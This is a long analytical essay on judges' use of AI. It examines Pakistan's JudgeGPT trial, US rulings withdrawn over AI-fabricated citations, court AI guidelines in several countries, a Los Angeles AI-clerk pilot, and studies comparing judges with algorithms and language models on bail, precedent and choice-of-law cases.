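Pakistan's court yearbooks count closed cases by district, not by judge. The researchers therefore worked out what share of each district's judges belonged to the first wave of 487, who took the targeted course in March and April 2024. They then compared how the number of closed cases changed in 2024 in districts with high and low shares. Their estimate is

$$\text{extra cases a year} = 9{,}239 \times \text{share of judges in the first wave}$$

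In the median district the share was about 20 per cent, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3 per cent of the yearly average of 29,201. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1,610 to 2,080. The estimate stayed positive when Mehmood and colleagues left out one region at a time, and it was far outside the range they got by randomly reshuffling the assignments.

There are several reasons to doubt this result, despite its apparent precision. A district's share depends partly on the random draw that put some volunteers in the first wave, but also on how many of its judges volunteered, which was not random. Districts with many keen judges may have been improving anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, which helps, but the yearly totals vary widely. Pakistan's district courts closed 1.8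 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and nearly 5 million in 2024. The average district closed about 14,000 more cases in 2024 than in 2023. If whatever caused that increase was slightly stronger in the keen districts, it could account for all 1,848.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The researchers calculate that each judge in the first wave closed about 462 more cases a year, an increase of a third. Users sent only 173,740 prompts in all of 2024. Even if none came from the second wave, which joined in September, that would be 357 prompts per first-wave judge. Each prompt, including those sent for homework, would have had to produce more than one extra closed case on average. A judge can use one good answer in many cases, and some may have learned to use ChatGPT as well, but such a large effect still seems unlikely for a drafting assistant.

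The paper's summary table also gives impossible values for the share of judges in the first wave, which should lie between 0 and 1 but has an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The mistake may be only in the table, but if the same values went into the main calculation, a few districts with impossible shares could have determined the result. An alternative calculation using the logarithm of the number of first-wave judges also gives a positive effect, but with the full set of controls its 95 per cent interval just includes zero.

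The researchers registered their plan before the trial. It mentioned faster case disposal as an aim but listed participation, use of the tool, attitudes and the text of judgments as the main outcomes. They explain that they did not have access to the court records at the time.

JudgeGPT may well have helped judges close more cases. The 6.3 per cent figure is too uncertain for a court to base a budget on, and so is the paper's estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50. That estimate assumes that courts would employ fewer judges, and it leaves out the cost of the people who built and maintained the program.

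### Appeals and the quality of judgments

To check whether faster work meant worse decisions, Mehmood and colleagues looked first at appeals, which averaged 19 per 1,000 closed cases. Appeals did not rise noticeably. At median exposure, the estimate is about 0.17 fewer appeals per 1,000 closed cases, a fall of less than 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 fewer to 0.02 more.

But an appeal shows only that a losing party was willing and able to contest the result. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, or doesn't realise that the judge misread a statute, won't appeal. If judges used the extra time to clear simple cases, the appeal rate could fall without their decisions improving. The figures also leave out appeals to the High Courts, and the researchers say it may take several years to learn how often higher courts reverse these judgments.

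The other evidence comes from opinions that judges submitted during the courses. The main results cover 259 judges, about one in six. A language model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began. It rated the later one better about 59 per cent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and 42 per cent for judges without JudgeGPT. The sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs and chose the same opinion as the model 71 per cent of the time, close to the 73 per cent rate at which they agreed with each other.

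The lawyers' check makes it less likely that the model simply preferred machine-like prose. But the lawyers compared two anonymous texts without seeing the evidence in the case, so their check doesn't show that the opinions were correct. They could easily have preferred a clear, well-organised judgment that misstated what a witness said.

Quality may also have fallen without the trial detecting it. The number of statutes and precedents cited fell by about 3 from an average of 7, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 9 fewer to 3 more.

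The trial doesn't measure how often judges adopted wrong answers from JudgeGPT. The researchers used a language model to sort the chat logs by type of request, but it saw only the judges' prompts, so the sorting doesn't show whether JudgeGPT's answers were right. The researchers have the full chat histories and about 4,000 opinions, so a direct test should be possible for at least some judges. Lawyers could check the answers for errors, then look for the wrong ones in the opinions.

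### Training as a safeguard

In the logs, 40 per cent of the average judge's conversations with JudgeGPT included an open legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. The average judge asked the program to improve their own text in about 17 per cent of conversations and to write new text in 15 per cent. In 4 per cent, they asked about a document they had pasted in, usually for a summary.

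As their instructors had recommended, judges who had taken the targeted course used a larger share of their conversations for editing and summarising, and a smaller share for open questions, than judges who had taken the generic course. A judge who asks for better grammar knows what the paragraph is supposed to say and can see if the meaning has changed, but one who asks what the limitation period is may have to look it up to check the answer.

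The training taught a kind of humility as a skill, in that the judges learned to give the program work in which they could catch its mistakes. They didn't have to trust AI less in general, and support for using it rose by about the same amount in both groups with JudgeGPT. General warnings have worked less well, as the bail experiment with former jurors showed. The generic course in Pakistan also covered the limits of AI, so the main difference between the two groups is that one heard about the risks and the other practised with the tool.

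Comparing percentages overstates the benefit, because the targeted course also made judges use JudgeGPT much more. A judge who took it sent over 200 prompts in 40 weeks. If about 40 per cent were open legal questions, that is at least 80. A judge who took the generic course sent fewer than 50 prompts in total. So the targeted course reduced the share of risky questions but almost certainly increased their number. Whether this led to more mistakes depends on how often judges checked the answers. The instructors told them to, but the paper doesn't report how often judges opened the footnotes.

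Summarising is also less safe than editing because a judge can check a summary for omissions only by reading the whole file, which makes the summary less useful.

The trial also can't show that training produced the extra closed cases. The court statistics end in December 2024, before the two comparison groups started in February 2025, so nobody has compared the output of judges who had the same program but took different courses. An appendix to the paper calls targeted training essential to maintaining the quality of decisions. The results don't establish this either, since opinions by judges who had JudgeGPT and the generic course scored no worse, although there were too few opinions to support a firm conclusion.

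### A rent dispute reaches the Supreme Court

Pakistan's Supreme Court approved of judges using such tools well before these results came out, in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (2025), a dispute over a house in Lahore. The Sindh High Court's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025) explains that Ishfaq had let the house to his brother Mushtaq for 35,000 rupees a month, and Mushtaq stopped paying in 2016. Ishfaq asked for an eviction order in 2018, lost, won on appeal, and lost again in the Lahore High Court. The Supreme Court ruled for him after more than seven years of what should have been a quick procedure.

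Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah used the delay as an occasion to discuss AI. The judgment endorsed its use for legal research, drafting and managing cases, and mentioned JudgeGPT by name. It also recommended software that assigns cases to judges at random, so that litigants can't pick a favourable one. It warned about opaque systems, false citations and automation bias. According to the newspaper Dawn, the court asked two national judicial bodies to draw up guidelines.

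The ruling's main limit is that AI may assist judges but never replace their judgment. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Pakistan* (2026) quotes the court as saying that AI tools "remain subordinate to judicial reasoning" and that responsibility for a decision's accuracy "rests entirely with the judge".

The chat logs show how hard it is to tell whether a judge has kept to that limit. In 17 per cent of the average judge's conversations, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to write or tidy the text. In another 18 per cent, the judge gave little beyond the facts and asked for a decision, the reasoning or a whole opinion. One judge described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

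A judge who asks this and then works through the case independently has used the program as an assistant, while one who copies the answer has let it decide. Both would leave the same prompt in the log, and both could sign the judgment in good conscience. Even the judge who works independently has seen a proposed result first, which may anchor the decision. Many of these conversations took place before the ruling, so they are not evidence that judges ignored it.

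Lawyers can also disagree about how much AI writing counts as assistance. In the case note *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Jamali, a serving trial judge in Sindh, points out that Pakistan's Code of Criminal Procedure requires the presiding officer to write or dictate each judgment. Jamali infers that a judgment must show human reasoning, and argues that the ruling does not support the "arbitrary use" of AI for writing judgments. The Sindh High Court's summary, however, includes drafting decisions among the tasks that AI can help with. Judges have already begun to use AI for drafting. Even in opinions by judges in the trial who had no access to JudgeGPT, a detection program classed 15 per cent of the text as AI-written, though such programs make mistakes.

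The ruling and the trial both come from people involved with the program. Mehmood and colleagues built the program they evaluated, and they thank Shah for guidance on its development. They declare no competing financial interests, and their paper includes many of the details that cast doubt on its main result. Still, an independent team should repeat the analysis once the 2025 court statistics are available.

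The guidelines the court had asked for came out on 29 April 2026, as reported in Dawn's *NJPMC issues guidelines for AI use in judicial institutions* (2026). The National Judicial Policy Making Committee's *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* allow AI to summarise documents and draft sample texts. A judge who uses it must record independent reasoning, be able to identify the passages AI generated, and explain how they were verified. Users are to report this through a standard system.

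The guidelines are weaker on training. They state that judges "must be provided appropriate training", but only that the committee's secretariat "may" coordinate courses. As of July 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government found no mandatory or systematic AI training for people working in Pakistan's criminal justice system. The judges in the trial volunteered for training, so the results may not apply to judges who would attend only if ordered to.

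The reporting system could be more useful than the general principles. If judges record which passages came from AI and how they checked them, and the courts appoint an auditor, the auditor can check a sample against the sources and count the errors the judges missed, a figure the trial did not provide.

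## Withdrawn US rulings and the rules courts have written

Pakistan now expects its judges to report their use of AI. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew a ruling that contained AI-generated errors. They explained how the errors had got in only after Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them that October. Their replies give a rare view of how a draft moves through a judge's chambers, although both judges were also defending themselves.

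### Two drafts that skipped review

The New Jersey case was a securities suit against CorMedix. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Neals did not allow staff to use generative AI for research or drafting, but he had told them so only orally. The law school also had its own ban. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several rounds of review, including a software check of citations. An early draft went onto the docket, the court's public record of the case, on 30 June 2025 without this review.

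The ruling was still there three weeks later, when defence lawyers wrote to point out the mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists fake quotations attributed to defendants among the errors in the two rulings, and a defendant's own lawyers are most likely to notice those. Neals removed the ruling and acknowledged the mistake in a footnote to the final opinion. He also put the ban in writing and strengthened the review procedure.

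A teachers' union and others challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, and Wingate temporarily blocked it on 20 July 2025. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches and summarises, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. Here too, the court issued an early draft without its final review.

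Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. It also attributed four quoted phrases to the law, including "institutional bias", that the law does not contain, and stated without evidence that three colleges or similar institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

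The state's lawyers objected within two days. The next day, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and took the first one off the public docket. At first he refused to explain the errors and called them "clerical", according to News From The States. He later told the Senate that by "clerical" he meant nobody had confirmed certain information, and that the core legal reasoning was not at fault. The second claim is hard to accept, because the order was about whether a statute was lawful and it misquoted the statute.

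The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate's letter to the Senate three months later didn't mention it. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the injunction that Wingate had since issued against the law and ordered the case moved to another judge. The majority called the mistakes "extraordinarily grave errors" and faulted his reading of Supreme Court precedents, but did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The court could examine the original order in the case record only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, which the opinion described as lucky.

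The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate, while a Los Angeles lawyer had received a $10,000 fine in 2025 for citing cases that don't exist. Litigants usually can't sue judges, and Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld immunity even for a judge accused of leaving a whole ruling to AI.

### Automation bias, delegation or a missed check?

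Both judges blamed the missed review, which Neals called "human error" and Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight". If they are right, the judges' own automation bias played little part, because a judge can't give too much weight to output he has not read. But neither judge said who put the draft on the docket or whether he himself had read it first.

The intern and the clerk may have shown automation bias, since they passed on false material that they could have checked against the file or a legal database. But someone who expects two more rounds of checking may leave an error in a rough draft without believing the draft is right.

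The corrected Mississippi ruling still cited a nonexistent case, although Wingate's chambers knew by 23 July that the original draft was unreliable. Perhaps the staff fixed the items the state had complained about and assumed that the rest was sound. That would be close to automation bias, though haste explains the error equally well. Either way, the error weakens the claim that one skipped review was the root cause, because the staff had a specific reason to check the second version.

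Delegation within chambers made both incidents possible. Judges have long signed opinions that clerks drafted, and they know roughly what mistakes clerks make. A tired clerk may misread a precedent but is unlikely to invent four witnesses, so a judge reviewing the draft has little reason to check that the witnesses exist. If the clerk has used AI and not mentioned it, the judge will be looking for the wrong kind of error. So clerks should tell the judge when they use AI, whatever the court decides to tell the parties.

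In both cases the opposing lawyers, not the court, found the errors. This is somewhat reassuring when both sides have lawyers with time to read a ruling closely, but less so for people who represent themselves.

### Guidance for federal judges

On 31 July 2025, nine days after lawyers complained about the two rulings, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff. According to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users remain accountable for everything AI produces and should independently verify it. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

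The Administrative Office calls these "general, non-technical suggestions", meant to apply until it has a permanent policy. Almost a year later, there was little more guidance. "There are no standards right now," Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told MLex for *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) explains that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy. It also reports that the National Center for State Courts, which advises state court systems, knew of no state that required AI training for judges.

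Many federal judges already use these tools. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and a majority of the 112 who replied used AI at least occasionally. That majority could be as few as 57 people, or 11 per cent of those asked, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. (Rodriguez co-wrote the survey.)

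Neals's ban is stricter than the guidance suggests. The intern broke the earlier ban without telling anyone, and although a written ban makes it harder to plead ignorance, it doesn't make secret use easier to detect. Neals also had to exempt ordinary research tools because many, including his citation checker, now contain AI that users can't avoid.

### California's SB 574

As it stood in June 2026, California's Senate Bill 574 would have required every judicial officer to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped to research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) records that another committee had agreed to replace this requirement with a review, every two years, of the state's existing standard for judges.

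The final text is weaker still. It requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to "publicly revisit" the standard and revise it as necessary, but sets no deadline or two-year cycle. The Assembly passed the bill 75 to 0, the Senate agreed to the changes 39 to 0, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Like most California laws, it should take effect in January 2027.

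The law requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and to tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document they submit, even for only two paragraphs of a motion. They may file only citations that a responsible attorney has personally verified, and a court can sanction them for filing any others. The law also bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Judges, however, need not tell the lawyers in a case when they use a chatbot to draft a ruling.

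If most research software contains generative AI, judges required to disclose their use of AI might have to attach the same notice to almost every ruling, and readers would soon ignore it. This is a reason to exempt judges, but it applies equally to lawyers' filings. A more useful notice would identify the passages AI drafted, which Pakistan's guidelines ask judges to be able to do.

For now, under California's Standard 10.80, a judge who uses generative AI in deciding cases "should" take reasonable steps to verify the material, including anything others prepared on the judge's behalf, and to correct errors. The judge "should" also keep nonpublic information out of public AI systems, remove biased content, and consider disclosure when AI creates content for the public.

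Separate local policies cover court staff, and courts must adopt them before allowing generative AI. The template, described in California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), covers all staff use of generative AI but judges' use only outside their adjudicative role. The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside County require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. Someone who rewrites one sentence of an AI draft could therefore argue that the rule no longer applies.

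### Rules that limit the task

Other rules restrict what AI may do rather than specify how carefully a judge must check it. The National Center for State Courts sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. This can help a court decide where to focus its checking, provided that people classify tasks correctly. A summary of a motion may look routine, but it shapes much of the decision if the judge reads nothing else.

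In France, a report by the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, accepted no use of AI to help judges decide cases. This position is clearer than asking judges to be careful, though an AI research tool can still influence their decisions.

The most detailed prohibitions are in India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, which an AI committee of the country's Supreme Court released in June 2026. The rules take effect in the Supreme Court only when the Chief Justice of India applies them there, and in each High Court and the courts below it only when that High Court's chief justice does so. Different provisions may also start on different dates, so the rules in force could vary across India for some time.

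The draft would stop AI from deciding bail or sentences and ban risk scores that predict whether someone will flee or reoffend, according to IAS Gyan's *SUPREME COURT DRAFT AI RULES 2026 EXPLAINED*. Dane County's printouts would be illegal in an Indian court that had adopted the rules. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* adds that courts could not use "black box" systems where they may affect personal liberty or legal rights, which would also exclude a secret formula like the one in COMPAS. Taken literally, this rule might stop courts from using language models to draft any order, because nobody can fully trace how the models produce their text and almost every order affects someone's rights.

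Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* cites an Indian case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had fabricated. A ban on decisions made by AI would not have prevented this, because a human judge made the decision.

In a 2026 consultation, Norway's bar association warned of automation bias. Rules that only require a person to make the decision do little to reduce it.

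### Forty orders in a day

Suppose a clerk in California uses AI to draft an order against a tenant who wants to reopen an eviction case. The ten cases cited in the draft are all real, but it states that the tenant admitted receiving the landlord's notice, when her declaration says she never got it. The clerk tidies two paragraphs and sends the order to a judge, who receives forty others that day.

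In eight hours the judge can give each order just under 12 minutes. If it takes 3 minutes to open a case and find the relevant passage, checking the ten citations would take half an hour, and the judge would still have to look at the declaration. Standard 10.80 calls for reasonable steps, so the judge asks whether the clerk has checked everything. The clerk says yes, and the judge signs. Under a policy like the one in Los Angeles, nobody has to disclose anything, because the clerk wrote part of the order. If the tenant appeals, the higher court can see that the order misstates her declaration, but it can't tell whether the judge took reasonable steps.

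Suppose the same draft arrives in Wingate's chambers, which follow the federal guidance and also have their own procedure. Since the incident, a second clerk must review every draft before it reaches Wingate, and staff must print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach the printouts to the final draft. An invented case would be obvious because there would be nothing to print. An inspector with access to the chambers' files could check a year later whether the printouts were there.

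The false statement about the tenant could still get through. The printouts contain the case law but not the evidence, so only the second clerk could catch the error before it reaches the judge, and that clerk may be just as busy. Many of the worst errors in Wingate's order concerned parties, witnesses and the wording of a statute, which printed cases would not have exposed. Attaching the cited pages of the record as well would be an improvement and would take little extra work.

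The same difference, between duties that leave a trace and duties that depend on someone's word, runs through the other rules.

| Rule | Main duty | What an inspector could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Federal interim guidance | Verify all AI output; consider disclosure | Errors in the ruling, but not whether the judge looked for them |
| California's Standard 10.80 | Take reasonable steps to verify and correct; consider disclosure | The same |
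| Los Angeles court policy | Disclose documents written entirely by AI | Whether there is a notice, but not whether there should have been one |
| Neals's chambers | No generative AI for research or drafting | Computer logs, if staff used the court's machines |
| Wingate's chambers | Second clerk's review; printed cases | The printouts, but not how closely anyone read them |
| India's draft | No risk scores; no AI decisions on bail or sentence | Whether the court bought or used a scoring tool, but not how far a draft swayed the judge |

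A court could learn a good deal about compliance with the untraceable duties by checking a sample of finished orders against the evidence. If one order in ten contained a factual error, a random sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one faulty order ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). None of the American rules described here requires such checks.

### The Los Angeles pilot

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing an AI clerk in February 2026. The tool, made by the company Learned Hand, combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use it to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which California judges often publish before a hearing so that lawyers can argue against them. The contract is worth about $314,000. Riverside County has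 a smaller pilot in which seven attorneys mainly draft research memos.

Learned Hand's announcement of the partnership quoted the court's presiding judge, Sergio Tapia, as saying that "as always, judges make the final decisions". Most of the criticism has been about how much that final say will mean as the tool spreads. LAist reports that the contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases, including on motions to exclude evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that a mistake there could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty one go.

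The sharpest dispute is over using the tool for petitions under the Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. A judge who attended a lunchtime presentation said, anonymously, that two colleagues had suggested the tool could one day draft tentative decisions on whether such petitions should go forward. The judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis", an effect known as anchoring. A public defender called the idea "bordering on unethical". The court replied that the contract permits this use but that no such use has begun.

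The type of case affects who can catch a mistake. In a civil suit, lawyers on both sides can read a tentative ruling before it takes effect. People in prison file Racial Justice Act petitions themselves, and the court appoints a lawyer only if the case appears to have merit. If a flawed draft led a judge to reject a petition at the start, the petitioner might have no lawyer with the time and training to find the flaw.

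Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, argues that courts can't hire enough people to keep up with their work. He says the company's tool has an advantage over human judges because people can test it, though he does not claim that it is free of bias. Experiments have tested human judges too, but running a program through the same thousand cases twice is much easier. His argument would be more persuasive if the company had published the results of its own tests, which it had not done when LAist's article appeared.

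The court says it is testing the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. Using decided motions protects the parties and lets the court assess the drafts by comparing them with real rulings. But because the judges ruled before seeing the drafts, these tests can't show what judges will do when they read a draft first, including whether it will anchor their decisions.

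## Machines compared with judges

Klapper's argument that programs are easier to test than judges supports giving AI a larger role than that of a clerk. If a program makes fewer mistakes than judges on the same cases, humility about human judgment is a reason to let the program decide. The best evidence for this comes from bail decisions, which depend on predictions that can be partly checked against later events.

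### Bail in New York City

Under New York law, bail judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 with the predictions of a program trained on the city's records. The program used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed hearings. It had no information about how defendants looked or spoke in court. (Most of the figures below come from the 2017 working paper and may differ slightly from the published ones.)

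Judges' decisions largely matched the program's ratings for low-risk defendants, more than 90 per cent of whom were released, but not for the riskiest defendants. The riskiest 1 per cent had an average predicted risk of 62.6 per cent, yet judges released almost half of them, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48 per cent risk. Given the average for the top 1 per cent, very few defendants can have had a predicted risk as high as 75 per cent.

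A judge might know that these people are risky and still not want to jail anyone before trial. To test this explanation, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges who heard similar cases in the same courthouses. If strict judges tolerate less risk, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 more of every 100 defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of them could have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third did. The extra jailing reduced missed hearings by 9.9 per cent, whereas jailing the riskiest people first would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent.

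The main figures come from a simulation in which the program ranks all defendants by risk and the court jails the riskiest first. If the court jails the same number of people as now, "crime", which here means failing to appear, falls by up to 24.7 per cent. If it instead keeps failures to appear at their current level, it can jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people. In 1,000 typical cases, the judges jailed 264 people and released 736, of whom about 112 missed court. Using the program could have cut either the number who missed court to about 84 or the number jailed to about 153.

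Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. It copied the judges' habits, good and bad, but applied them consistently. Releasing defendants in the order that this program predicted judges would prefer gave better results than the judges' real decisions. In New York, whatever made judges depart from their own habits, perhaps a mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on average. This is the most awkward result for judges, because discretion is usually defended on the grounds that the things judges see that are missing from the records help them decide.

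### What the bail result assumes

The simulation gets round the selective-labels problem by assuming that the people in jail would have behaved like released people with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues found qualitatively similar gains under much less favourable assumptions. They also found smaller gains in data from 40 large urban counties: 18.8 per cent less crime or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail.

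The simulation also assumes that judges and the program have the same goal. The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran dispute this in *Judge AI* (2026), pointing out that many New York judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, although the statute left these out. Concern for safety does not explain the judges' results, because jailing people in order of flight risk also reduced other crimes, including violent ones. But a judge may think it wrong to jail someone over a petty charge, however likely they are to miss court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor. These judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have thought jail would be unfair.

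Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tried to separate the two by examining the same court data one judge at a time. Suppose a judge releases one group of young defendants, half of whom miss court, and jails another, of whom at most 30 per cent would have missed it. The 30 per cent limit comes from similar people whom more lenient judges released. If flight risk is the judge's only reason to treat the groups differently, the judge has ranked their risk wrongly, and no private information about the defendants could justify the ranking.

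Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that at least five of the 25 busiest judges (20 per cent) made systematic mistakes of this kind. These judges reacted too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The result held when the researchers allowed for judges who treat defendants differently based on race and age, or on race and whether the charge is a felony.

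Judges can make mistakes without failing this test, so the true share may be higher. But a judge who predicts well can also fail it. For example, a judge might avoid jailing parents of small children despite knowing that they often miss hearings. The records do not show who has children, so this leniency would look like a failure to recognise risk. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reforms.

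Rambachan's results support a limited role for the program. Using it only for the very high-risk and very low-risk defendants about whom judges made systematic mistakes did at least as well as leaving the judges in charge. It improved a combined measure of missed hearings and jailing by up to 20 per cent. Replacing the judges entirely made that measure up to 25 per cent worse under some weightings of the two harms.

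A simulation also assumes that courts follow the program exactly, but the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study often overrode it, mostly without improving on it. Two of Kleinberg's co-authors, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), later found in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that algorithms in the justice system had often helped less than people expected, and that some had done harm.

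Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because its goals are narrower than those of sentencing. They warned that it would be "foolish" to claim an improvement in sentencing based only on better predictions of reoffending.

### A war-crimes appeal

No later event shows whether a judge interpreted a statute correctly. Experimenters can still test this by writing a case in which the law points to a particular answer. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave such a case to 31 US federal judges in a study published in 2016, and Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

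The case was an appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting an army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Half of the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction because it did not require this proof, and the other half received one that supported reversal because it did. The defendant also varied between a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation and a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

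This 2×2 design combines two precedents with two defendants, giving four versions of the case. By changing one and keeping the other the same, researchers can measure how much a judge's decision depends on precedent and how much it depends on sympathy for the defendant.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. They also had results from 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested later. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction. Most of these percentages are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

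| | Judges | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 40% | 100% | 91% |
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal, sympathetic defendant | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Precedent supports reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 88% | 72% | 61% |

Judges upheld the conviction in 93 per cent of cases with the unsympathetic defendant, but 56 per cent with the sympathetic one. None mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-4o or the students, and both were more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported it.

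The table supports a weaker claim than Posner and Saran's, which is that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. GPT-4o's decision matched the precedent in 61 of 100 runs, compared with 13 of the 31 judges' decisions. When the precedent pointed to reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction 76 per cent of the time. These results do not show strict obedience to the law, although departing from the precedent was not necessarily a mistake, because it was persuasive and not binding.

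The judges' results are also uncertain, because only about eight judges considered each version and they had an hour to decide. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so the apparent effect of sympathy could partly be prejudice. GPT-4o worked from summaries because the trial judgment alone, at about 164,000 words, was too long for its input. The summaries may have left out some of the details meant to arouse sympathy. Newer models could read the full documents. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight tests with them, and in one of those four it worked against the sympathetic defendant.

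Posner and Saran deny that GPT-4o was the better judge, because its decisions resembled the students' and few people think students make better judges than professionals. This argument assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. Students may be worse than professionals at running a trial or assessing a witness but better at ignoring a defendant's personality.

### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

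For their next study, Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case, which Spamann and Daniel Klerman had given to 61 federal judges. A woman suffers severe injuries when her friend crashes the car, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

Wyoming has a clear rule that judges use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied which state that was and which of the two friends deserved more sympathy, making eight versions.

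Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. The judges were right 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Sympathy for either person had no clear effect on their decisions, but they seem to have disliked the cap, which the law required in 46 per cent of their cases and they applied in 31 per cent.

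Averaged over the different versions, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77 per cent of the time and South Dakota's standard about 45 per cent. Posner and Saran doubt that all the departures from the standard were errors, since its text also requires judges to consider where the injury happened. The fairest comparison between GPT-5 and the judges is therefore under Wyoming's rule, where GPT-5 still did better, but by a smaller margin.

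Some departures from the law may have been deliberate. Legal realism holds that judges do, and sometimes should, bend rules that produce unjust results. The judges who resisted the cap held a respectable position, since the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019, after the experiment. But the driver would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, and he was entitled to whatever protection the law gave him. Most of the written reasons did not mention the cap's effect.

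A useful test is whether the judge gives the real reason. A judge who declares a cap unjust or unconstitutional gives the driver something to challenge on appeal and the legislature a reason to reconsider the law. A judge who quietly finds that Nebraska has the closer connection does neither, and that judge's written opinion could be exactly the same if the hidden motive were dislike of people from Kansas.

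### Closeness to the average judge

Sentencing has no agreed right answer, even in an experiment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) asked 123 retired judges to sentence the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences typically were. Perry and colleagues therefore suggest that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

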